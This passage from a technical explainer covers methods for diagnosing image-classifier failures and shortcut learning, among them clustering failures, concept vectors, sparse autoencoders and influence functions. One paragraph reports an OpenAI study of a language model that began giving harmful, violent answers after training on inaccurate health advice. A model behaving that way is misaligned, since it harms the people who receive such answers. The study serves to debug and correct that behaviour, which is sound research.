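| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% |

An engineer who looks at five images per group reviews 80 images for the gaze network instead of 5,371. In some groups, the eyelid covered most of the pupil. In others, the eye was looking almost exactly along the boundary between two labels. One group contained eyes looking straight ahead, which none of the eight labels covered. None of these problems is a shortcut. The first two may call for better images or more training examples, but the last requires a new label.

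The simulator recorded settings such as head angle and eyelid opening for each image, so the researchers could check what a group had in common. For each setting, they calculated

reduction = 1 − (variance within the group / variance among all failed images)

They counted a group as explained if some setting known to cause trouble varied at least 50% less within the group than among all the failures, and if its average within the group was close to a value where errors were likely. By this standard, HUDD explained 87% of the groups for gaze, 57% for open or closed eyes and 88% for head position.

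This check can confirm only causes that the researchers listed beforehand. They examined the remaining groups by eye and found plausible causes too. In two groups of head images, for instance, the people showed their teeth, which never happened in the training images. Such findings are useful leads, but nobody tested whether hiding the teeth would correct the model's answer.

They also found that every group varied less than the full set of failures in at least one setting, but this result is weaker than it sounds. For gaze, they examined 13 settings, and a random group has roughly an even chance of varying a little less in each. If the settings varied independently, a random group would almost certainly vary less in at least one.

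### What the retraining gains show

HUDD also uses its groups of failures to choose new training images, selecting those closest to each group from a fresh collection. Engineers label them, and the software duplicates images from the smaller groups until all groups are the same size. The network then continues training on these images and the original ones.

Retraining with HUDD raised accuracy by 0.3 to 30.2 percentage points, but most of this improvement didn't depend on the groups. Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two methods that used the same number of new images but didn't select them HUDD's way. HUDD's advantage over the better of the two was 0.3 to 2.1 points. The head-position network, for example, gained 24.1 points with HUDD and 22.7 with the better alternative. A large gain after retraining is therefore poor evidence that the groups had identified the causes of failure.

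### Grouping failures by appearance

HUDD needs access to the network's internal calculations, but its successor, SAFE, needs only the failed images, so an investigator with black-box access can use it. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction* (2022) introduced SAFE, and Attaoui and colleagues later turned it into a tool that runs in a web browser.

SAFE passes each failed image through VGG-16, a public network trained on ImageNet, and uses the network's activations to describe the image. It compresses each description to 256 numbers and groups the images with a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN. DBSCAN marks an image as a core point if enough other images lie within a set distance of it, then joins neighbouring core points and the images around them into one group. Groups can therefore have any shape, and images far from every core point are left ungrouped.

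To compare the tools, the researchers listed settings at which errors were likely, such as a gaze angle on the boundary between two labels. They then counted how many of these settings the groups covered.

| | SAFE | HUDD |
|---|---|---|
| Risky values covered, gaze direction | 92% | 71% |
| Risky values covered, open or closed eyes | 64% | 50% |
| Risky values covered, head position | 80% | 60% |
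| Time to form the groups | 2.5 to 3.5 minutes | 16 to 65 minutes |
| Memory | 0.8 to 74 MB | 3,551 to 78,641 MB |

Retraining with images selected by SAFE improved accuracy by up to 35% over the original networks.

SAFE covers more of the listed conditions and needs far less computation. But its descriptions come from VGG-16, so they capture how a different network represents the failed images, not which features the original network relied on. SAFE may group two pictures of drivers in sunglasses even if the original network failed on them for different reasons. A small tag might barely affect the description. The horse photographs suggest that this risk is real, because the researchers found the tag by clustering heatmaps but not by clustering the photographs' pixels. This is not a direct test of SAFE, which clusters VGG-16's richer descriptions instead of pixels.

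When a simulator generated the images, an investigator can also fit a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions, to the simulator's settings. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) mentions methods that do this. The tree might show that errors occur when the head is turned far to the left and the light is weak. Real photographs don't come with a list of settings, so this method rarely works after an actual incident.

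Looking only at failures also makes a missing cue hard to spot. In the hospital example, the misdiagnosed healthy patients' X-rays all have a tag in the corner, which an investigator could notice. The misdiagnosed sick patients' X-rays look like ordinary pictures of the disease. They lack the tag that appears on the correctly labelled X-rays of sick patients, so the investigator needs those for comparison.

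### Finding slices with a mixture model

A slice is a group of inputs that share a property and on which the model fails unusually often. Slice discovery methods look for slices by examining correct and incorrect answers together. Many work in an embedding space, where the representations of similar images lie close together.

Domino, a method published by Eyuboglu and colleagues in 2022, is a well-known example. Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *What could go wrong?*, describe it as a mixture model that divides the data according to classification errors. A mixture model assumes that every image came from one of several hidden groups, and estimates which group is most likely. For slice discovery, the model has to consider the image's appearance, its correct label and the classifier's answer. The weight of group j for one image can then take the form

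weight_j = π_j × p_j(z) × [P_j(y) × P_j(ŷ)]^γ

Here π_j is group j's share of all images, and p_j(z) measures how well the image's embedding z fits the group. P_j(y) and P_j(ŷ) are how often the image's correct label y and the classifier's answer ŷ occur in that group. The exponent γ sets how much labels and answers count compared with appearance. Dividing a group's weight by the sum of all the groups' weights gives the probability that the image belongs to that group.

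Suppose there are two equally large groups of healthy patients. The classifier labels 5% of group A "sick" and 90% of group B. A new X-ray of a healthy patient fits group A slightly better by appearance, with values of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The correct label is "healthy" in both groups, so it makes no difference here. With γ = 1, the result depends on the classifier's answer:

| Classifier's answer | Weight of A | Weight of B | Probability of B |
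|---|---|---|---|
| "Sick" | 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 | 92% |
| "Healthy" | 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57 | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 | 7% |

Based on appearance alone, the probability of B would be 40% in both cases. The software starts with rough guesses about the groups. It then calculates these probabilities for every image, uses them to update its description of each group, and repeats these two steps until the results barely change.

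If γ is 0, the groups reflect only appearance and may have nothing to do with errors. If γ is very large, the method puts all the false alarms together, whatever the images look like, and an investigator learns nothing about their cause. The embedding also has to capture the relevant property. If the network that produced it doesn't encode small marks in the corners of X-rays, no choice of γ will separate the patients by their tags.

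### Describing a group in words

Someone must describe what a group of images has in common before the group can provide a hypothesis. Some methods generate this description automatically, often with CLIP, which places images and sentences in the same embedding space. According to Csurka and colleagues, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the whole class from that of the group, then looks for the sentences closest to the result.

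Csurka and colleagues define when such a sentence describes a failure. Let A be the model's average performance on all images, and let A_s be its average on the images that sentence s fits. The sentence describes a failure mode if

A_s < A − β

where the user chooses the margin β. If a model is right about 80% of all street scenes but only 60% of scenes at night, "a street at night" qualifies with a margin of 10 points.

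The method starts with a large list of candidate sentences and divides the images into easy and hard ones, using the model's confidence if the correct answers are unavailable. It clusters the two sets separately and matches each hard group with the nearest easy group. Because the matched groups have similar content, sentences that fit only the hard group are more likely to explain the difficulty.

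With invented similarity scores, the comparison might look like this:

| Sentence | Hard group | Nearest easy group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A street with parked cars" | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| "A street at night" | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| "A photo with a purple tint" | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Choosing the sentence that best fits the hard group would give "parked cars", which describes the easy group just as well. Choosing the sentence with the largest difference in fit between the groups would give "purple tint", which fits neither well. Csurka and colleagues therefore also tested a version that requires a minimum similarity to the hard group, normally 0.25. In this example, that version would select "a street at night".

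They also proposed two measures for scoring the results. The hardness ratio is the share of selected sentences that meet the definition of a failure mode. The coverage ratio is the share of a group's images that a selected sentence fits. A method needs both, since a sentence can describe a real weakness of the model without describing the group it is attached to.

This approach has two weaknesses when the cause is a shortcut. A model that relies on the hospital tag may be very confident when it is wrong, so splitting the images by confidence would put its errors among the easy cases. The definition can also miss the tag. In the hospital example, accuracy is 95% both overall and on X-rays with a tag, so "an X-ray with a tag" doesn't count as a failure mode. It does count if the investigator applies the definition only to healthy patients, for whom accuracy is 95% overall and 0% with a tag.

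### Testing the description automatically

A list of candidate sentences can contain only causes that a person or a language model has proposed. *NEMO*, a 2026 benchmark, removes this restriction by requiring free-text explanations. A language model scores whether each explanation describes the factor that caused the error.

*NEMO* also presents SciTX, a method that uses models able to process both images and text. It works in four stages:

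1. Observation: retrieve images that provide a useful contrast with the one the classifier got wrong.
2. Hypothesis: generate several possible causes from the differences.
3. Experiment: change the image according to each hypothesis and run the classifier again.
4. Conclusion: choose the hypothesis whose change moves the prediction furthest towards the correct label.

If f_y is the classifier's score for the correct label y, x is the original image and x_h is the version edited to test hypothesis h, the last stage chooses the h with the largest value of

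f_y(x_h) − f_y(x)

Suppose a classifier labels a husky "wolf" and gives "husky" a score of 0.2. Removing the snow raises that score to 0.7, while removing the dog's collar raises it to 0.25, so SciTX would identify the snow.

The method scored higher on the benchmark than methods that retrieve sentences from a fixed list, including versions aided by multimodal models. AI practitioners who compared the explanations also ranked it first, although people can prefer an unfaithful explanation.

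The experiment stage is a major improvement over naming whatever a group has in common, because it checks whether the suspected cause affects the answer. However, the edit may change more than the suspected cause. Choosing the largest effect also favours drastic edits, since replacing a whole background usually changes more of the image than removing a tag. A successful edit to one photograph explains only that error. To show that the classifier relies on snow in general, an investigator would have to make the same edit to many photographs, including some that weren't used to form the hypothesis.

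### When people misread a group

Without such tests, the diagnosis depends on what people notice in a few images. Fahmy and colleagues assumed that five images per group would be enough and left a user study for later work. Their checks of simulator settings measure whether the images in a group share a property, which is easier to establish than whether an engineer would identify that property correctly.

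Coincidences are common in small samples. Suppose 60% of all failed images show a person with glasses, and the glasses have nothing to do with the errors. Five images picked at random from a group of failures would all show glasses about 8% of the time (0.6^5). An engineer who checks 20 groups this way has about an 80% chance of seeing this at least once. Comparing the group with correctly labelled images would help, since about 60% of those might show glasses too.

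Some shortcuts also produce no clear group. *Ensuring medical AI safety* notes that when SpRAy clusters ordinary heatmaps, it can find only shortcuts that appear in a well-defined place. The copyright tag was ideal because it always appeared along the bottom of the picture. A sticker that can appear anywhere lights up different cells of the grid each time, so its heatmaps may not look alike. Clustering the scores of internal layers, as HUDD does, may help.

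Very rare cases are harder still. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images into groups for repairing models, it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. Part of the difficulty comes from how SpRAy builds its graph. The small hospital test set from earlier has 50 sick patients, two or three of them without tags. The logarithm of 50 is about 4, so SpRAy connects each heatmap to its four nearest neighbours. A patient without a tag can be connected to at most two others without tags, so at least two of the connections must lead to patients with tags. The patients without tags therefore can't form a separate group, however distinctive their heatmaps are. With 500 sick patients, 25 of them without tags, each heatmap has about six neighbours, and a separate group becomes possible.

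Lowering k would allow smaller groups, but it would also split the other images into accidental clusters that someone must inspect. Collecting more cases is safer, but the cases that would reveal a shortcut are by definition uncommon. An investigator who already suspects the tag can create such cases by removing it from ordinary X-rays. If the shortcut is unknown, the investigator may have only the two or three original failures to study.

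## Features inside the network

When there are too few failures to group, an investigator with white-box access can instead examine what the network computes between the pixels and the label. Each layer turns the image into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. If some combination of these numbers responds to hospital tags, the investigator can measure how strongly the answer "sick" depends on that combination, even on X-rays the model labelled correctly.

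### Concept vectors

A concept vector is a direction in a network's activations that stands for a human-named property, such as stripes or a tag. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to fit such a vector and score its influence. Their method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), has five steps:

1. Collect images that show the concept and random images for comparison. In one test, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
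2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1 and pointing towards the concept images.
4. For each image x of the class under study, calculate how fast the class score h would rise if the activations f(x) moved slightly along v. This is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
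5. Report the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons. X-rays with a tag have average activations of (4, 3), and random X-rays have (1, −1). If both sets are equally spread out in every direction, the vector points along the difference between the averages, (3, 4), so v = (0.6, 0.8). The investigator then examines five sick patients:

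| X-ray | Gradient of the "sick" score | S(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | 1.0 |
| B | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| C | (−1, 0.5) | −0.2 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |
| E | (0.1, 0) | 0.06 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score counts only signs, so X-ray E contributes as much as X-ray A, and 0.8 does not mean that the tag accounts for 80% of the decision. TCAV also shares the weakness of plain gradients, so it would not count the tag at all in the earlier two-input model with a capped score.

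Any two sets of images, even random ones, produce a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. This test removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

To check TCAV's scores against a known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, which were more reliable for some networks than for others. They then removed the captions and measured how much accuracy fell. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores matched. For cucumbers, networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. People who saw heatmaps of such networks identified the more important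 cue only 52% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

TCAV also helped explain why a model that graded diabetic eye disease often rated mild cases as moderate. It showed that the model's "mild" grade was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease. The doctor who reviewed this finding said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

Above all, the method requires someone to name the concept first. An investigator who has never thought of hospital tags has no reason to collect examples of them, and low scores for lungs, ribs and heart would not reveal the tag. The examples also have to isolate the concept. If most of the tagged X-rays come from sick patients, the vector will point partly towards the disease. Kim and colleagues avoided this in the caption experiment by shuffling all the pixels outside the caption. For X-rays, an investigator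 could use copies of the same images with and without a tag.

### Inspecting a class feature by feature

Other methods start from the network's features and ask a person to name them afterwards. Many use the penultimate layer, because the score for a class k is simply a weighted sum of its activations:

f_k(x) = Σ_j w_kj φ_j(x) + b_k

Here φ_j(x) is the activation of neuron j, w_kj is its weight for class k, and b_k is a constant. An inspector can therefore see how much each neuron adds to the score.

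Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, look for features that separate a model's failures from its successes. Their tool, Barlow, takes these features from a second, robust network, trained to keep its answer despite small image changes designed to fool it. Altering an image to excite one neuron of a robust network often produces a recognisable object, while doing the same with an ordinary network usually produces noise. Barlow selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the examined model fails, then builds a small decision tree from them.

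The examined model's error rate on images of purses was 31%. It rose to 42% when a feature that responded to buckles was weak, and those images contained 64% of the errors on purses. These figures imply an error rate of about 21% for the remaining purses. A buckle is part of a purse, so relying on it too much would be an overemphasis on one valid cue rather than a shortcut. However, the tree does not show that the examined model uses buckles, because the features come from the other network. Purses without buckles may be harder to recognise for some other reason.

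Barlow can miss a shortcut that produces right answers. If every hummingbird in the data appears beside a feeder, a model that relies on feeders makes no errors for the tree to explain. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore ignore errors and rank neurons by their average contribution to a class:

importance of neuron j for class i = (average activation of j) × w_ij

The average covers the images that the robust network assigns to class i. Crowd workers reviewed the five top-ranked neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes. For each neuron, five workers saw the five images that activated it most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to activate it further. They then judged whether the neuron responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background. They judged that 160 of the 1,160 neurons responded to something other than the object, and these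 neurons affected 93 classes.

The researchers then added noise to the regions that these neurons highlighted and measured how much the accuracy of standard models fell. For the class "drake", noise on any of the shortcut regions reduced accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, while noise on any region of the bird itself reduced it by less than 5. Across all classes, the drop in accuracy for four standard models did not differ significantly between the two kinds of region. This supports the view that the models use both kinds, although noise also makes an image unnatural. Singla and Feizi note that their method may miss properties without a clear location, such as a person's gender.

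In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argue that ranking single neurons by their average contribution often selects several that respond to similar images. They look instead for combinations of neurons whose contributions vary within a class. In an invented example, one neuron adds 5 to the "hummingbird" score on every hummingbird photograph, and another adds 4 on the 15% that show a feeder and nothing on the rest. The second neuron averages only 0.6, so it ranks low, but it accounts for all the variation. This method can miss a cue that is present in every image of the class, because the cue's contribution does not vary.

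Their method uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. It has four stages:

1. For every training image of a class, list each neuron's contribution to the class score, w_kj φ_j(x), and find the principal components of these lists.
2. For each of the top 128 components, start from a plain grey image and alter it to excite the component.
3. Keep the ten components whose generated images the network assigns to the class most confidently.
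4. Ask a person whether the generated image and the five strongest training images show mainly something other than the class object.

The person needed about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 shortcut components remained in 233 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues then tested the suspected shortcuts on real photographs that showed the shortcut but not the object. Several ordinary networks labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an available label. This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the object is absent and the photographs are unaltered.

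The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 shortcuts. They measured how often a model gives the class a higher probability on a random real picture of it than on a random shortcut picture. A perfect model scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The robust network scored 0.630. ConvNeXt-L, an ordinary network with 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet, scored 0.803, or 0.910 when first trained on a larger collection with many more labels. These scores do not measure how often shortcuts cause errors in normal use, because the researchers kept only photographs that had already fooled at least two of four chosen networks.

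### Searching neurons by their meaning

Inspecting neurons one by one is slow because a large network has many thousands. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to automate the search. For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly, about 30 in the ImageNet tests, and crops them to the relevant part. It passes the crops through a model such as CLIP and averages the resulting embeddings. A user can type "watermark" to find the neurons whose average embedding is closest to the embedding of that word. A variant of LRP calculates how much each neuron contributes to a class.

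For an audit, the user writes one list of valid concepts and another of suspected shortcuts. A neuron that matches a valid concept needs no further attention, and one that matches a suspected shortcut confirms a known risk. Some important neurons match neither list, so the user inspects them by hand. When Dreyer and colleagues audited the class "ox" in a ResNet50 network, these unmatched neurons responded to palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. The training photographs often showed farmers ploughing with oxen. In each of 26 other classes, the network used some background or shortcut features, such as snow for "shovel".

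A network can rely on a feature without being misled by it. The researchers generated images that contained no ox but did contain a palm tree, a cart, an Indian person, or all three. When only one cue was present, the network's "ox" scores for these images were almost completely separate from its scores for real oxen (above 0.98 on the 0.5-to-1 measure described above). With all three cues, the figure fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely labels for more than half of the images. An auditor who tested only one cue at a time would have underestimated the problem.

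In a skin cancer model, SemanticLens found neurons that responded to rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. Dreyer and colleagues removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the penultimate layer, but this reduced the model's sensitivity to these shortcuts only slightly. Adding a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%. Retraining on images with artificial rulers, plasters and tints worked much better. The removed neurons probably responded to the shortcuts, but other neurons must have carried much of the same information.

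### Sparse autoencoders and concept circuits

One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label and hard to remove cleanly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Given activations a, it calculates feature strengths z and uses them to rebuild the activations:

z = φ(W_enc a), â = W_dec z

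The function φ sets weak responses to zero. Training minimises the error ‖a − â‖² plus a penalty for using many features at once. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature in the activations.

Suppose an X-ray network has a feature "tag" with direction (0.8, 0.6) and a feature "pacemaker" with direction (0.8, −0.6). An image with a strong tag might produce activations of (1.6, 1.2), one with a strong pacemaker (1.6, −1.2), and one with weaker signals from both (1.6, 0). The first neuron's activation is 1.6 in all three cases. The autoencoder distinguishes them as two units of "tag", two units of "pacemaker", and one unit of each. It learns these features without anyone naming them first, so a person has to interpret them after training.

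A sparse autoencoder describes one layer at a time. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, wanted to see how features in different layers of a vision transformer affect one another, so they used a cross-layer transcoder. It also uses a dictionary of sparse features, but it learns to predict the output of part of each layer from features in that layer and the layers before it. The connection from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

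w(s→t) = (sum of the directions s writes to the layers in between) · (the direction t reads)

The strength of the connection between two features depends only on the transcoder's weights, not on any particular image. Because two features can be strongly connected but rarely active together, the researchers multiply this strength by how often both are active. They call the resulting network of features a concept circuit.

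In one method for finding shortcuts, researchers identify the feature that most influences a class and look for earlier features that connect strongly to it. They then count how often each earlier feature is active at the same time as that feature in pictures of the class from three separate collections.

| Connection to the class feature | Active together in pictures of the class | Interpretation |
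|---|---|---|
| Strong | Rarely | Shortcut |
| Strong | Often | Genuine feature of the class |
| Weak | Often | Common but not distinctive |

In a transformer trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti as a shortcut for "freight car" and bird feeders as a shortcut for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues had already found both shortcuts using a different method, which makes the agreement encouraging. But Chen and colleagues do not report how many other flagged features were false alarms or how many known shortcuts the rule missed.

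The rule will probably fail for some common shortcuts. Grass appears with cows in nearly every collection of photographs, so the rule would classify grass as a genuine feature of cows. A rare but valid feature, such as an unusual breed's markings, could look like a shortcut. The rule therefore works best for a cue that was common in the training data and is rare in the comparison pictures.

Chen and colleagues tested the circuits by replacing features with their average values and measuring accuracy on 50 ImageNet classes. For CLIP, replacing the ten features with the strongest weighted connections lowered accuracy from 60% to 22%, while replacing random features gave 66%. The same replacement lowered accuracy from 70% to 44% for the transformer trained on ImageNet and from 76% to 62% for DINO, a model trained without labels. These results show that the strong connections affect the models'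 answers, but they don't establish that the features labelled as shortcuts are shortcuts.

A second experiment concerned a known shortcut in the Waterbirds benchmark. Landbirds usually appear in front of land and waterbirds in front of water, so a classifier tends to mistake a waterbird on land for a landbird. The researchers compared the features that CLIP used on the two backgrounds. They assumed that features specific to one background were unrelated to the bird, and replaced them with their averages.

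| Features replaced or removed | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 48% |
| Chosen with a sparse autoencoder | 99% | 53% |
| Chosen with a newer sparse autoencoder, BatchTopK | 97% | 56% |
| Chosen by hand with SpLiCE, which describes images in words | 97% | 60% |
| Chosen with a concept circuit | 95% | 71% |
| Random active features | 100% | 22% |

The concept circuit gave the largest improvement, and the standard sparse autoencoder gave only five points. The comparison used equal dictionary sizes, but the people who ran it also proposed the winning method. They reported results only for birds on land. Results for landbirds on water would show more clearly whether the change had made the classifier less dependent on backgrounds or just more likely to predict "waterbird". Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their circuits only indirectly capture attention,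 the part of a transformer that moves information between image patches.

### Whether the encoder or the head is at fault

After a failure, it helps to know which part of the network to examine. An image classifier has an encoder, which turns the picture into a representation, and a classification head, which turns the representation into a label. If the encoder represents a ship as something like a frog, the head is unlikely to label it correctly, but if the representation is good, the error comes from the head.

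Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, use CLIP to tell these cases apart. They first learn a map r(z) = Mz + d from the examined network's representations to CLIP's. For each misclassified image, they then compare CLIP's label for the image with the label CLIP's classifier gives to the mapped representation.

| Correct label | CLIP, from the image | CLIP, from the translated representation | Conclusion |
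|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | Ship | Frog | Encoder error |
| Ship | Ship | Ship | Head error |
| Ship | Something else | Any | No conclusion |

The network, a ResNet18 that sorts images into ten classes, misclassified 163 of 5,000 test images. CLIP classified 145 of these correctly, and the method attributed 61 of those 145 errors to the encoder and 84 to the head.

To validate the method, Hu and colleagues damaged the network by randomising some of its weights. When they damaged the encoder, the method attributed 4,271 errors to the encoder and 405 to the head. When they damaged the head, it attributed 101 errors to the encoder and 4,571 to the head. The method was much less accurate when they damaged only a single block of layers inside the encoder, attributing 1,183 errors to the encoder and 3,064 to the head.

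The method assumes that the translation is accurate. On test images, the map explained about 79% of the variation in CLIP's representations, so some apparent encoder errors may come from the translation. Randomised weights are also a cruder fault than a learned shortcut. If an encoder represents both the lungs and the tag well but the head gives the tag too much weight, the fault is in the head. The method could be used to attribute the fault to the head only if the tag in the translated representation did not mislead CLIP's own classifier.

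### From an active feature to a cause

All these tools can list features that are unusually active when the model fails. A feature on the list may have caused the failure, or it may only accompany the cause. Suppose an X-ray network has a feature t for the tag and another, b, for a white border that the same machine prints around the image. The network labels a patient "sick" if the score 2t + 0.1b − 1 is above 0. In the healthy patients it misdiagnoses, t = 1 and b = 3, so the score is 1.3. In other healthy patients, both features are 0 and the score is −1.

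| | Tag feature | Border feature |
|---|---|---|
| Extra activity in the failures | 1 | 3 |
| Contribution to the score | 2 | 0.3 |
| Score after removing it from a failure | −0.7, "healthy" | 1.0, "sick" |
| Score after adding it to a correct case | 1.0, "sick" | −0.7, "healthy" |

The border feature ranks first by activity, although it can neither produce nor prevent the error. The last two rows show that the tag feature causes the error, since removing it makes the failure disappear and adding it to a correct case creates one. If any one of several features would be enough to cause the error, an investigator may have to remove them together, as with the obstacles on the track.

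OpenAI has tested the same distinction in language models. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that was trained on inaccurate health advice and began to give harmful answers on other subjects too. Testing each of about two million autoencoder features separately would have taken too long, so they estimated each one's effect as −(g · d)((a − ā) · d), where d is the feature's direction, a is the current activations, ā is their usual average, and g is the gradient of a loss that falls as the answer becomes more likely. They selected the 100 features whose estimates differed most between harmful and acceptable answers to the same prompts, and the 100 whose activity differed most between this model and a well-behaved one. They then strengthened or suppressed each selected feature and had another model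 grade the new answers. More of the features chosen by estimated effect changed the model's behaviour, and the average change was larger.

An intervention on a feature needs a control, because disturbing a network can change its predictions regardless of what the feature represents. In the Waterbirds experiment, replacing random active features lowered accuracy on images of waterbirds on land from 48% to 22%. An investigator should therefore also remove random features of similar strength. If this makes the failure disappear just as often as removing the chosen feature does, the chosen feature has no special role.

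Changing a feature inside the network shows that the failure depends on that feature, but not what in the picture activated it. To find that out, the investigator has to edit the image. Suppose removing the tag from the recorded X-ray deactivates the feature and corrects the answer, and restoring the feature's activity while leaving the tag out brings the error back. This is evidence that the tag caused the error by activating the feature.

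### When a feature's label is wrong

People usually label a feature by looking at the few images that activate it most, but these images may have several things in common. Singla and colleagues show a neuron whose most activating images all contained sky, water and ground. Only a heatmap suggested that it responded to the ground. For another neuron, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body in one image, its tail in another and its face in a third. Amplifying the feature suggested that this neuron responded to limbs and tail.

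A label can also be correct for one class and too narrow for others. Neuhaus and colleagues labelled a component of the class "hummingbird" as "bird feeder", because the training images that activated it most strongly showed feeders. When they used the component to search nine million other photographs, many of the results were red flowers. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, so the component may respond to something feeders and flowers share. Removing feeders from the training data could therefore leave part of the shortcut in place.

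Singla and Feizi report that labels based on five images held in 95% of cases when checked against the 65 strongest images in the same class. That is good evidence that labels hold within a class, but it does not address this problem, because the flowers appeared only in pictures without hummingbirds.

Automatic labels have similar limits. GPT-5 described the texts that most activated the strongest feature in the OpenAI study as long political arguments. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model wrote violent and inflammatory answers, so they named it "provocative" instead. Dreyer and colleagues point out that CLIP may represent a zebra's stripes and a striped fish similarly even if the examined network represents them quite differently. They propose measuring how similar the images that most activate a neuron are to one another, and whether they fall into separate clusters.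 These measures agreed well with human judgements in a study with more than 200 participants. They can help identify neurons that are hard to label, but a clear set of images can still suggest the wrong property.

An investigator can test a feature's label by using it to make predictions. If the feature represents feeders, it should respond to feeders with no red parts and should not respond to red flowers when no feeder is present.

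## Tracing a failure back to the training data

Inspecting a network's features may show that it relies on the hospital tag, but not how it came to do so. An investigator who also has the training data can look for images whose removal would have changed the wrong prediction. The direct method is to delete one image, retrain the model and compare the two models. Doing this for 10,000 images takes 10,000 training runs, so researchers usually estimate the effect of each removal instead, a task they call data attribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that leaving out one image seldom changes a model's overall behaviour much, although some images matter more than others for a particular prediction.

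### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took their estimate from robust statistics, which studies how strongly single observations affect a result. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, a measure of the model's error on image z when its weights are θ. Training on n images finds the weights θ̂ with the lowest average loss. At that point, the pulls of all the training images on the weights cancel out. If image z counts slightly more, by an amount ε, it pulls the weights a little further its way until the other images' resistance balances the extra pull:

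shift in weights ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n. For the misread image z_test, this gives

change in loss on z_test ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A negative result means the model's error would have been smaller without z. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) gives the direction and strength with which z pushes the weights, and the push is strongest for images the model still gets wrong. The gradient for z_test shows which weights the failed prediction depends on. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂. Its inverse gives an image more influence when few other images constrain the weights in the same direction.

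Suppose a hospital trains a model on 10,000 X-rays, half of them from sick patients. One scanner prints a tag on its images. Of the 300 X-rays with this tag, 285 are from sick patients and 15 are from healthy ones. For simplicity, let a single weight θ be the "sick" score for every tagged X-ray, and let the loss be half the squared difference between the score and the correct label (1 for sick, 0 for healthy). Training then sets θ to 285/300, or 0.95, so the model misdiagnoses healthy patients whose X-rays have the tag.

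Only 300 of the 10,000 images resist a change in θ, so H is 0.03. Removing one image changes the score by about (1/10,000) × (1/0.03) × its gradient:

| Image removed | Gradient | Estimated change in score | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, with tag | −0.05 | −0.00017 | −0.00017 |
| Healthy, with tag | 0.95 | +0.00317 | +0.00318 |
| Any image without a tag | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all 10,000 X-rays had a tag, H would be 1 and a gradient of the same size would have about 1/33 of the effect.

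The theory assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks don't have. Koh and Liang found that their estimates closely matched actual retraining for a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, the correlation between the estimates and retraining was 0.86. A modern network has millions of weights, so its Hessian would have millions of rows and columns. Koh and Liang therefore approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient without building the full Hessian.

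The researchers also used the method to explain a fault they had planted in hospital records. Their model predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving three who had returned and one who had not. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. Inspecting the model's weights would not have exposed the problem, because 14 of its 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

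### From influential images to a collection error

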